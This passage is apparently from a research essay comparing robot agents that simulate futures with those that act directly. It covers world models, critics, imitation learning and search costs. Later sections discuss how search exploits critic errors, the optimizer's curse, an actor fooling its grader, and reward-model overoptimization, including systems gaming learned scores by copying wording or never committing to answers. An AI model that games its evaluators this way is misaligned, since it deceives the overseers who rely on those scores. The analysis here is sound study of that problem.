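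The result weakens one advantage of generated goals, which is that people can look at them. If a robot makes only one pass over noise, its owner has no picture to check before it moves. The result also leaves open whether prediction is the best way to make a robot adaptable. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence that generates no video, succeeded in 84.4% of the trials with changed conditions. That was better than Simple-WAM, but π0.5 had been trained on far more robot data. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings come from a video model with 5 billion parameters that was not trained on robot data at that scale.

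### Where the critic comes back

DreamZero and Simple-WAM learn by imitation and contain no value function. Other systems of the same family add one to choose between futures. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) presents a video model that NVIDIA retrained to output actions, future images and an estimate of future reward. It succeeds 98.5% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 67.1% on RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens. On harder tasks, it does better when it plans with its own predictions and reward estimates. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a robot that considers several possible subtasks, generates an image of how each would end, and has a value model rate each one on a five-level scale from clearly wrong to clearly correct. DreamDojo, another system covered in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, unrolls futures for a separate value model to score.

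Scores can also enter through the training data. π0.7 runs without a critic, but people rated the quality of its training episodes from 1 to 5, and the robot always works with the instruction "quality 5". Some of the episodes came from specialist robots that had trained by reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues removed either the labels or the episodes that robots had recorded on their own, performance fell on every task in the comparison.

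### Does the agent do without a model of the future?

A density of future states is itself a predictive model. If $\gamma$ is zero, $p^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $g$, which is what a world model predicts. With a higher $\gamma$, the density predicts further ahead in one jump, but only for the policy it was trained on, whereas an ordinary world model can predict the results of any sequence of actions.

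An agent can also search an explicit world model backwards from its goals. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes an active inference agent that learns a small arcade game and plans this way. The agent first deletes every transition into a state that brings punishment. Next, it finds the states from which it could reach a goal in one step, then those from which it could reach one in two, and continues until it arrives at its present state. It moves to a state one step nearer the goal and repeats the search. The search does not score plans, but the agent still uses expected free energy to choose among the options that the search leaves open. The number of steps to the nearest goal ranks states just as a value function would with a reward of minus one per step. The method needs a list of distinct states and fairly certain knowledge of how they connect.

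#### The theorem that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't become general without learning how its environment works. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, which the agent observes completely. The probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another never changes, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. Goals can be sequences of subgoals or choices between such sequences, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The proof also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic and that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

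Under these conditions, someone who can see only which action the policy chooses for each goal can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The calculation relies on goals that offer a choice. Suppose we want to know how often a robot drops wet mugs. We could ask it to pick up a wet mug 100 times and either drop it at most ten times or drop it more than ten times. We would require a different first move for each option. A competent robot chooses the more likely option, so its first move shows which one that is. If we raise the threshold until the robot switches, we learn roughly how often it drops mugs.

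When an event has a probability of one half, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent at depth 101 is off by at most 0.07, and the estimate from an agent half as successful is off by at most 0.10. At depth 2, the limit is 0.71 even for a perfect agent, which is too large to be useful. When the probability is one in a thousand, the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 101 can be off by 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so a very capable agent can still have a poor model of unusual accidents. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

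The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent has a separate world model or uses this information to simulate anything. A policy that reacts in a single pass could satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also leave open what happens when the agent sees only part of the world, as every robot with a camera does, so the result doesn't directly cover π0.7 or DreamZero.

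They also prove an exception to the theorem. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its very next action, we can't infer anything definite about the transition probabilities from its choices. An inverse dynamics model has this kind of task. It can follow a series of nearby targets without predicting where they lead, but something else has to choose targets that lead somewhere useful. The exception doesn't cover a robot that reliably completes long tasks by following such targets.

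#### One future, biased toward success

In DreamZero, the video generator sets the targets by simulating a future. The robot follows that one future, whereas a planner would simulate many and compare them. After initial training on web video, the generator learned from recordings of people operating the robot to do useful tasks, so it probably tends to show the task going well. For example, if the mug were glued to the counter, the generator would probably still show the gripper lifting it.

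A world model that takes actions as an input could predict what happens if the robot pulls harder or leaves the mug alone. DreamZero's video generator receives only the camera views, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, so it can't be given an action and used to predict the result. Information that the mug is stuck reaches DreamZero only after the robot has pulled, when real camera frames replace the generated ones.

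## What does an agent gain and lose by not unrolling futures?

An agent that acts without simulating and comparing possible futures decides quickly and avoids the errors that build up in long simulations. But it may copy bad habits from its training data, mistake luck for skill, fail to combine separate experiences, or do damage that a simulation would have predicted. Some of these problems come from lacking a value function, so simulating futures is not the only way to fix them.

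### The cost of search

An agent that can take $b$ actions at each step and looks $h$ steps ahead faces $b^h$ possible sequences. With ten actions, there are 100 sequences of two steps and ten billion of ten steps. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that some tasks allow no shortcut. If only one sequence earns a reward and the agent gets no clues along the way, it has to try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one.

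A robot's movements vary continuously, so planners can't list them all, and most take samples instead. To choose one movement toward a goal image, V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 in total, even when it looks only one step ahead. Assran and colleagues measured 16 seconds per movement on a single graphics card. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took 18 movements, or nearly five minutes of computing.

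Running the same search with Cosmos, a video generator retrained to predict the results of actions, took four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many candidates. At that rate, the same task would take over an hour. Simple-WAM, which doesn't compare futures, produces a block of actions in 75 milliseconds, although that measurement comes from a different set-up.

The slow search did succeed more often when Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a goal-conditioned policy that also works from goal images. Octo had already learned from over a million robot recordings, and they trained it further, with relabelled goals, on the collection that V-JEPA 2-AC's recordings came from. Each figure below covers 20 trials, split between two laboratories that neither system had seen.

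| Task (success rate, %) | V-JEPA 2-AC (rollouts) | Octo (no rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75 | 15 |
| Carry a box to a position | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

The two systems also differ in how they process images and in their earlier training data, so we can't attribute the whole gap to rollouts. Rollouts also didn't guarantee success, since the Cosmos planner used them and never grasped a cup or placed an object.

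### Errors in long rollouts

A learned world model makes a small error at every step. In training it mostly predicts from real states, but in a rollout it has to predict from its own previous prediction, so new errors add to old ones. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$, the total after $h$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}).$$

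With $\varepsilon=1$ mm and $L=1.2$, the error can reach 26 mm after ten steps and 187 mm after twenty. If $L$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each step and the total levels off.

Even a single step can be noticeably wrong. In one test of V-JEPA 2-AC, the movement with the model's best rating went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one. Assran and colleagues trained the model to predict two steps in a row from its own output to make its rollouts more accurate, but they still name accumulating errors and the growing number of sequences as the two obstacles to planning far ahead. Observing the scene again after each movement corrects the robot's estimate of where things are, but errors accumulate again in the next rollout.

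Designers therefore keep rollouts short, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can get stuck in a position that resembles the goal, with the task undone, as Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) explain in *PILOT*. To put a cup in a bowl, for example, a gripper near the bowl first has to move away and fetch the cup, which makes the scene look less like the goal image for a while. The planner scores those moves as a step backward. When they gave such a planner a real photograph of each finished task, it failed in all 80 trials on a robot arm. V-JEPA 2-AC avoided this problem because people gave it images of the intermediate stages.

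A more accurate world model wouldn't be enough to fix this. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that a common measure of distance to a goal image gave a robot arm little guidance when the arm was far from its goal. The measure tracked the arm's real distance poorly even when the researchers computed it from actual camera images instead of predictions. Long tasks therefore need something besides short rollouts, such as a value function or a series of intermediate targets.

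### Copying habits

The simplest way to act on a desired outcome is to assume that it will happen and predict what the agent would do next. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, examine this approach, which includes goal-conditioned policies trained by imitation as well as decision transformers, which take a desired total reward as input. Such a policy learns

$$p(a\mid s,\text{success})=\frac{p(\text{success}\mid s,a)\;p(a\mid s)}{p(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

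The first factor in the numerator measures how well an action works, and the second measures how often it appears in the data. An action can therefore score higher than a better one if it is common enough in the data.

Suppose a robot learns from 1,000 recordings of people using a remote-controlled arm to lift a mug. In 100 of them the gripper takes the handle, which works 90% of the time. In the other 900 it pinches the rim, which works 30% of the time. The successful recordings consist of 90 handle grips and 270 rim grips, so a robot that conditions on success pinches the rim 75% of the time. It lifts the mug in 45% of attempts, compared with 36% in the recordings and 90% if it always used the handle. If it always chose the most common action among the successes, it would always pinch the rim and lift the mug only 30% of the time, less often than the people did.

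The robot can improve by practising and then learning from its own successes. In this example, each round triples the odds of using the handle, so the share of handle grips rises from 25% to 50%, 75% and 90%. Each round requires a new batch of real attempts. The contrastive methods described earlier avoid the problem more directly by training a critic, whose score compares how likely each action is to lead to the goal, regardless of how common the action is.

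In the comments on *On Goal-Models*, one reader calls the decision transformer a great toy model of an agent that has a goal but no utility function. The reader says it takes little compute to run and does a decent job, but doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the outcome. It also doesn't model cause and effect. For example, people may have pinched the rim only when they could see that the handle was cracked. If the robot's camera doesn't show cracks, the robot can't learn from the recordings when the rim is the better choice.

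### Mistaking luck for skill

Conditioning can also go wrong when every action is equally common. Paster and colleagues describe a game with three actions, each taken in a third of the recordings. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One of the two gambles gives an average reward of −2.5, but half the time it also gives 1. Among the recordings that end with a reward of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. An agent that imitates these recordings gambles a third of the time and gets an average reward of −0.17, although the safe action would give it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the recordings that end with a reward of 1 never include a lost gamble.

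Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when this approach works. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before time $t$, including the latest action, and let $z$ be the goal. With unlimited data, a policy that conditions on $z$ achieves it reliably exactly when

$$p(s_t\mid h_t)=p(s_t\mid h_t,z),$$

which means that knowing the goal will be reached doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The condition holds when the outcome of every action is certain. It often fails for final states as well as for payoffs. If people sometimes tossed a mug onto the drying rack and it landed safely half the time, then every toss that ended with the mug on the rack is a successful one. A robot given a picture of the mug on the rack would learn to toss mugs from examples in which none ever broke.

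ESPER deals with luck by sorting recordings into groups. It trains the sorting so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help a second network predict what the environment will do. The groups then reflect the agent's choices and not its luck. ESPER labels each recording with the average return for its group, and the policy conditions on that average. Because the average covers both lucky and unlucky attempts, it is an estimate of value, so ESPER brings back part of what a value function does.

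On a scale where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling game, 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048. A decision transformer, which uses plain conditioning, scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 in the same games. CQL, a strong value-based method, scored 1.0, 0.61 and 0.70, so it did worse than the decision transformer in Connect Four.

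### Joining parts of separate recordings

Suppose one recording shows a robot moving a mug from the table to the counter, another shows it moving a mug from the counter to the rack, and none shows the whole route. Combining such pieces is called stitching. A planner can do it by running its world model through the first part and on into the second. A value function can do it because learning passes the value of the rack back to the counter and then to the table. A policy trained by imitation gets only goals that came later in the same recording. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) points out that such a policy has no explicit way to infer reachability beyond the transitions in the demonstrations.

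*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tests this and other abilities on a large set of simulated tasks. Every agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without rewards, then has to reach goals given as states. In the stitching tests, each recording covers at most four cells of a maze, and the agent has to combine up to eight recordings to reach a goal.

None of the methods in the table below uses rollouts. GCBC imitates recordings with relabelled goals and learns no value function. CRL is the contrastive method from the previous section. GCIQL learns a Q-function by passing values back one step at a time. HIQL learns a value function and uses it to train two policies, one that chooses a subgoal and one that reaches it.

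| Task (success rate, %) | GCBC | CRL | GCIQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long recordings | 24 | 83 | 34 | 91 |
| Same robot and maze, short recordings to join | 3 | 11 | 7 | 67 |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze, short recordings | 29 | 36 | 12 | 88 |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball, open arena, short recordings | 24 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Arm rearranging two cubes | 1 | 10 | 40 | 6 |
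| Arm using a drawer, a window and locks | 5 | 19 | 51 | 38 |
| Arm solving a nine-button puzzle | 2 | 3 | 95 | 12 |

In the large maze, HIQL kept most of its success when it had to join short recordings, while CRL fell from 83% to 11%. The two methods learn different value functions. *GTRL* (2026) explains that a method like CRL learns how well the policy that made the recordings would do, not the best policy. If no recording goes from the start to the goal, CRL has no examples in which that goal follows that start. Methods that pass values back one step at a time can still connect the two, but each update inherits errors from the one before. Some newer methods use shortcuts, such as the rule that going from A to C can't take longer than going from A to B and then from B to C.

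Learning a value function doesn't always help. In the ball-dribbling test, imitation did better than all the value-based methods. With the four-legged robot in the largest maze and short recordings, HIQL succeeded 2% of the time and every other method scored zero. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark. When the agent was a simple point moving through a large maze, basic imitation succeeded 25% of the time, the best value-based method 50%, and FBC, a stronger imitation method, 71%. The ranking varied across the five goals. One value-based method reached the third goal every time, while FBC reached it 76% of the time.

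Value functions can also be too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. Park and colleagues added teleporters to the large maze, which send the agent to one of three exits at random, including one that is a dead end. With the four-legged robot, HIQL's success fell from 91% to 42%, and CRL's fell from 83% to 53%. GCBC scored 24% without teleporters and 26% with them. With the moving point, QRL, another value-based method, fell from 86% to 4%. HIQL and QRL learn the values of states but not of actions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an action from chance, so they overestimate the value of using the teleporters.

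### How far ahead does an agent need to look?

In standard active inference, the agent looks ahead by predicting the states that each full sequence of actions would produce and measuring how far their distribution is from the one it prefers. A sequence at distance $G$ gets a weight of $e^{-G}$. The agent adds up the weights of all sequences that begin with the same action and takes the action with the highest total.

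In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) ask when this procedure earns the most reward. They assume that the agent knows all the transition probabilities and that its preferred distribution gives all its probability to the states with the highest reward. They prove that when the standard version plans one step ahead, its choices are Bellman-optimal, meaning that no other policy can earn more expected reward from any state. This guarantee doesn't extend to longer plans.

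This version simulates futures, but it fixes each sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a mug stands on a turntable in a deep cupboard. The robot can try to grab it where it is, which works 60% of the time. Or it can spin the turntable, which stops with the mug at the left or the right with equal probability, and then reach for the mug. Spinning always works if the robot looks before it reaches. But the fixed sequences "spin, reach left" and "spin, reach right" each work only half the time, so an agent that compares fixed sequences tries to grab the mug straight away. Replanning after the first action doesn't help, because the robot has already chosen not to spin. V-JEPA 2-AC also scores fixed sequences, so it could make the same mistake.

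A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, given what it sees by then. It scores an action by

$$G(s,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,p^*(s')\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'}G(s',a')\Big],$$

where $q(s'\mid s,a)$ is the predicted distribution of the next state, and the second term disappears at the last step. In the turntable example, this version spins first. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it makes Bellman-optimal choices over any finite number of steps, under the same assumptions, because it then does the same calculation as backward induction. That method starts at the last decision and works back to the first. When several actions earn the most reward, the agent takes the one that leaves its future states most varied, which keeps its options open.

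Backward induction takes little computation when the agent can list all the states. With camera images it can't, so it has to search a tree of actions and outcomes that grows exponentially with depth. The reader who commented on decision transformers makes a similar point. Such an agent chooses its action partly by predicting how it will choose later ones, and these predictions can be far from optimal. Fixing the problem completely amounts to a tree search, which can take a lot of computation.

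Laidlaw and colleagues found that many tasks don't require searching through possible futures. They calculated every state and transition for 155 tasks from common reinforcement-learning benchmarks, including 67 based on Atari games. They then rated each action by the total reward the agent could expect if it acted at random afterwards. In 104 of the tasks, always taking the highest-rated action was optimal.

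Tasks with this property also tend to be easier for PPO, which found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks that have it and 15 of the 51 that don't. A random agent's prospects are often a good guide to choosing an action, because getting closer to a reward helps even an agent that moves at random afterwards. They are a poor guide when success requires care at every later step. For example, picking up a full tray of glasses is a good first step for a careful robot, but a robot that then moved at random would drop it, so leaving the tray alone would get the higher rating.

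For the harder tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues designed an algorithm called GORP. It tries every sequence of $k$ actions and estimates how good each resulting state is by acting at random from there. The effective horizon combines $k$ with the number of random trials needed, and GORP's running time grows exponentially with this horizon instead of the full length of the task. For most of the 155 tasks, the effective horizon is much shorter than the task. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN, a standard algorithm, in more than half of the tasks.

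This helps explain why agents without rollouts do as well as they do. A contrastive critic estimates where the average behaviour in the recordings would lead, and if estimates based on random behaviour often rank actions correctly, estimates based on average behaviour may too. But none of the 155 tasks lasts more than 200 steps, and every action in them has a certain result, so the finding doesn't cover games of chance like the turntable. A second commenter on *On Goal-Models* thought the result nearly restated how these algorithms work. They begin by exploring at random, so their first value estimates describe a random policy, and it would be odd if they failed when those estimates were already good enough. A third said that random behaviour is a fair stand-in for what happens next in a market, where it hardly matters who the buyer is, but not when sending tribute to a king, where the outcome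 depends on how that particular king responds.

### Consequences that nobody simulated

Suppose a robot has a picture of the mug on the drying rack as its goal, and a wine glass stands in the way. A planner with a good world model could predict that the arm will knock the glass over and choose another path. A policy that maps the current view and the picture directly to a movement makes no such prediction. It may avoid the glass if its training data included similar scenes, but otherwise the robot can detect the mistake only after hitting the glass.

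Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) make a general case for simulation in *Critiques of World Models*. They want a world model to simulate every possibility an agent could act on, including ones it has never met. As in the kitchen example at the start, the agent would then choose the action with the highest total of reward and later value, but here the total is averaged over the different ways the world might respond. They compare two ways a self-interested person could react to someone crying. The person could follow a simple rule and offer help to stop the crying, or could imagine several results before deciding, such as becoming exhausted, or the crying continuing but the other person being grateful.

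Xing and colleagues also expect knowledge of how the world works to carry over to new tasks, as a scuba diver's experience might help with walking on the moon. Their proposal trains agents by reinforcement learning on simulated experience, as R-AIF does, so the trained policy can respond immediately, without running every simulation at the moment it acts. However, its training covers only the situations simulated beforehand.

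A world model can also rank several actions proposed by an ordinary policy. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes systems that do this by predicted feasibility, progress or safety. The world model can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. Its ranking can also be wrong, because a predicted future may look convincing but be physically impossible, and a high score may reflect how a scene looks rather than how well the task is going.

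One argument, made on an alignment forum in March 2026, is that predictions get worse when goals influence them. Someone who can't bear to think about a bad outcome may stop imagining futures that contain it, and so be unprepared when it happens. The suggested alternative is to simulate the future without favouring any outcome, choose only the present step, and leave later choices to a future self who will know more. A planner can do this if its world model and goal are separate, but DreamZero can't, because the single future it generates serves as both prediction and goal. The argument comes from observing people, though, and no experiment with artificial agents supports it.

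Prediction and choice are hard to keep apart when a plan has many parts, because the agent has to predict some of its own decisions in order to make others. A writer choosing an audience for a blog post needs to predict which ideas the post will contain, but the writer also chooses those ideas, and that choice depends on the audience. The recursive version of active inference deals with this by working out the later choices first, which is possible only when there are few enough of them.

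### Generating a target and then checking it

Some systems keep the speed of generating a target directly but check the target before the robot acts. Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) found in *GHIL-Glue* that image and video generators sometimes produce a picture that fits the current scene but doesn't help with the instruction. If the robot follows that picture, the next one starts from the wrong scene and tends to drift further off task, so errors can compound even without a world model.

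Their system generates several subgoals and keeps the one that a classifier rates most likely to bring progress. The classifier takes the current view, the proposed subgoal and the instruction as input. It is trained on steps from successful recordings and on three kinds of wrong example: a real step with a mismatched instruction, a real view with an unrelated subgoal, and a real step in reverse order. From the reversed steps, it learns to distinguish progress from undoing the work. The classifier is a critic, but it rates one subgoal image at a time and needs neither a reward nor a rollout.

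Hatch and colleagues added the classifier to UniPi and SuSIE, two 2023 systems that generate a video or an image of the future. They also trained the policies and the classifier to tolerate small flaws in generated images, by varying the colours and cropping of the current view and the goal image separately. Together, these changes raised success by 27% in simulation and 23% on a real robot, relative to the original systems. A 23% relative gain would raise a success rate of 40% to about 49%. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the gains from each change alone. Picking the highest-scoring picture risks favouring those that the classifier overrates.

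*Dream What I Can* (2026) uses scores earlier, to choose which frames of a demonstration to use as subgoals. One score measures whether the robot can reach the frame from where it is, and the other how far the task has progressed. The method needs both because a frame near the end of the task shows more progress but is harder to reach from the start. For folding a box, it picks twelve frames.

Unlike these two systems, *SAGE* (2026) predicts what a particular movement will do. It predicts a subgoal, generates several plausible action sequences for reaching it, and uses a world model to pick the one whose predicted result is closest to the subgoal. The sequences come from a network trained on recorded behaviour, because most random sequences do nothing useful.

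PILOT, built by Liu and colleagues, works similarly. A video generator turns an instruction into six subgoal images. A robot policy called π0 proposes the next two movements, and a search with a world model adjusts them to bring the robot closer to the current subgoal. The robot carries out the first movement, looks again, and moves on to the next subgoal after two rounds. Because each subgoal is nearby, looking two steps ahead is enough to detect progress, and fetching the cup no longer seems to take the robot further from its goal.

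Liu and colleagues tested each combination on four tasks, with 20 trials per task on a real arm.

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Search toward a photograph of the finished task | 0.0 |
| π0 alone | 13.8 |
| Generated subgoals and search | 55.0 |
| Generated subgoals, search and suggestions from π0 | 68.8 |

The generator and π0 each had only ten demonstrations per task. The world model also learned from about five hours of aimless robot movements, which show what actions do but contain no information about any task. Some of the advantage over π0 alone may come from this extra data. Even a weak policy can help the search, since the search can move away from a bad suggestion. In a simulated block-pushing task, a policy that succeeded only 3.3% of the time by itself still made the search more efficient. PILOT's main weakness is that it follows a fixed schedule, moving on to the next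 subgoal even if the robot has fallen behind.

Researchers are also reducing the computation that rollouts require. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that compares candidate action sequences by predicting each one's final result directly from the current view, without predicting the states in between. This saves time and removes the step-by-step feedback through which errors compound, but the model must learn to predict further ahead in a single step. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that proposes actions, predicts their outcome, and revises them in light of the goal before the robot moves. It succeeded in 97% of trials on the LIBERO-Goal tasks and used about 94% less computation per decision than Patch Policy, a competing method.

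## Is a desired-state model harder to exploit than a critic?

Any agent that searches for a high score, such as a robot choosing among generated subgoal images, tends to pick options that its critic overrates, and a wider search makes this worse. The main safety argument for a desired-state model is that the agent can draw one target from it and work towards that target without such a search. This argument applies only to the choice of target, not to what the agent does to reach it, and it requires the agent to sample the target rather than look for the most probable state.

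### How a search finds a critic's errors

Suppose a critic scores plans for tidying a kitchen and rates almost all of them sensibly, but one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the critic. Such a plan might push the clutter to a spot the camera can't see, and the critic scores it higher than any plan that doesn't exploit the flaw. A robot that compares ten random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one of these plans and choosing it. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%, although the critic is as accurate as before. A robot that follows the critic's gradient doesn't depend on chance to find such a plan, because it keeps adjusting its plan to raise the score.

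Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the option with the highest of many uncertain estimates, it tends to turn out worse than estimated, because it often ranks first partly through an error in its favour.

In 2022, alignment researchers debated what the curse implies for very capable AI. Suppose we build a diamond-making AI from an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that cares only about the grade will look for anything that raises it, including plans that fool the grader. The main example was a mother who wants her child to do well at school. She could make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first, the child does his homework either way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and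 unconsciously gives better ratings to plans that involve the gym, so the child who cares about her ratings starts spending time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, and eventually a nonsensical plan that earns an enormous rating without any work. The child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a plan.

This argument is about what a finished agent aims for, not about using a grader during training. It also allows for ordinary comparison of plans. Someone who picks one of three research projects by gut feeling may choose badly because of a passing mood, but with only three options, a disastrous error is unlikely.

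Opponents replied that a goal can go wrong however the agent represents it. A trainer might reward an AI for making diamonds without noticing that some of them were pictures of diamonds, and the AI might then pursue pictures with all its ability. They added that a grader only has to be good enough that the actor can't find its mistakes, and that the grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. Considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, since safety also depends on how the agent came up with them.

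The defence was that a slightly wrong goal does less damage than a slightly wrong grader. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds, but an actor needs to find only one plan, out of an astronomical number, that its grader wrongly rates highly. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* adds that an agent's values don't have to withstand attack, because they guide its search rather than being what the search maximises. It also predicts that agents able to think about their own thinking will avoid inputs that would trigger errors in their values.

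An agent with a desired-state model is like the child who cares about working hard, because it doesn't search for the kitchen that a critic would rate highest. The objection about training still applies, though. If someone cleared the counter in a few of the example photographs by piling everything on the floor, the model will sometimes output a desired state with a pile on the floor.

### How far an agent can push a learned score

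Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimises a learned score too hard. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check the true quality of the answers.

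They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

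where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d=\alpha/\beta$, while the learned score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A bigger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at about the same divergence.

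Overoptimization can still lower quality when there is no separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the language model directly on preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

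A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour the answers that optimisation finds. In one case the paper describes, an automated search for better prompts raised a score for well-aligned explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the system got no more precise at identifying defects. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar result for a legal reasoning model tested on 84 questions. The features that its score rewarded became more common while its accuracy fell. Never committing to an answer was the best strategy because the score didn't penalise it.

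The newest measurements ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence from the original model, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that the expected gain in true quality is at most

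$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

When $K$ is smaller than the logarithm, more optimisation can help. Once $K$ exceeds it, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. The logarithm grows very slowly, so with $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For their smallest learned reward models, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ fit almost as well as the square-root curve, and the two could be distinguished statistically only for the larger reward models.

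Their proof covers any policy that uses the comparisons, whether or not it trains a critic. Under the same assumptions, a desired-state model learned from those comparisons has the same upper limit on performance. It may be harder to optimize past the point where true performance peaks, but it can't learn more about what people want than the data contain.

### Designs from a generator and designs from a search

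Engineers have directly compared sampling with search for improving designs using only existing data. They have past designs with measured scores and want a better design, but can't test new ones during the process. One approach trains a critic to predict a design's score, then changes the design to raise the prediction. The other trains a generator to produce designs with a given score, then uses it to generate designs by requesting a high score. The generator closely resembles a desired-state model, with the requested score as its context.

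*Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (Kumar and Levine, 2019) introduced a generator of this kind, the model inversion network (MIN). It takes a score $y$ and a random vector $z$ and outputs a design $x=f^{-1}(y,z)$. Kumar and Levine argue that a search can easily find an image that a critic misjudges, because the critic takes any combination of pixels as input and nearly all combinations are meaningless. A MIN takes only a single number and random noise as input, and it has to learn what valid designs look like to produce any at all.

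In one experiment, the aim was to draw handwritten digits with the thickest possible strokes. Gradient ascent on a critic turned on pixels that weren't part of any digit, and the images no longer looked like characters. The MIN produced thick strokes that still resembled digits. When it was also given which digit to draw, its images averaged 237.6 on the thickness score, compared with 149.0 in the data.

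But this result didn't come from sampling alone. When Kumar and Levine simply asked the MIN for the highest score in the data, it sometimes drew invalid characters. The full method also trains a critic $f$ and solves

$$\max_{y,z}\ f\big(f^{-1}(y,z)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|y-f(f^{-1}(y,z))\big|\le\epsilon_1,\quad \log p_0(z)>\epsilon_2.$$

The method therefore uses a critic again, but with restrictions. The search can vary only the requested score and the noise, the critic's score must roughly match the requested one, and the noise must be of a kind that was common in the generator's training.

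#### Later results on the same kind of problem

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) turned the problem into a standard set of tests. In the Ant and D'Kitty tasks, the design is the body of a four-legged robot, described by about 60 numbers. In Superconductor, it is a material meant to superconduct at a high temperature, and in the two TF Bind tasks, it is a short DNA sequence meant to bind strongly to a protein. In the paper's comparison, plain gradient ascent on a critic was competitive with the generative methods on four of eight tasks, though it was sensitive to details such as the number of steps.

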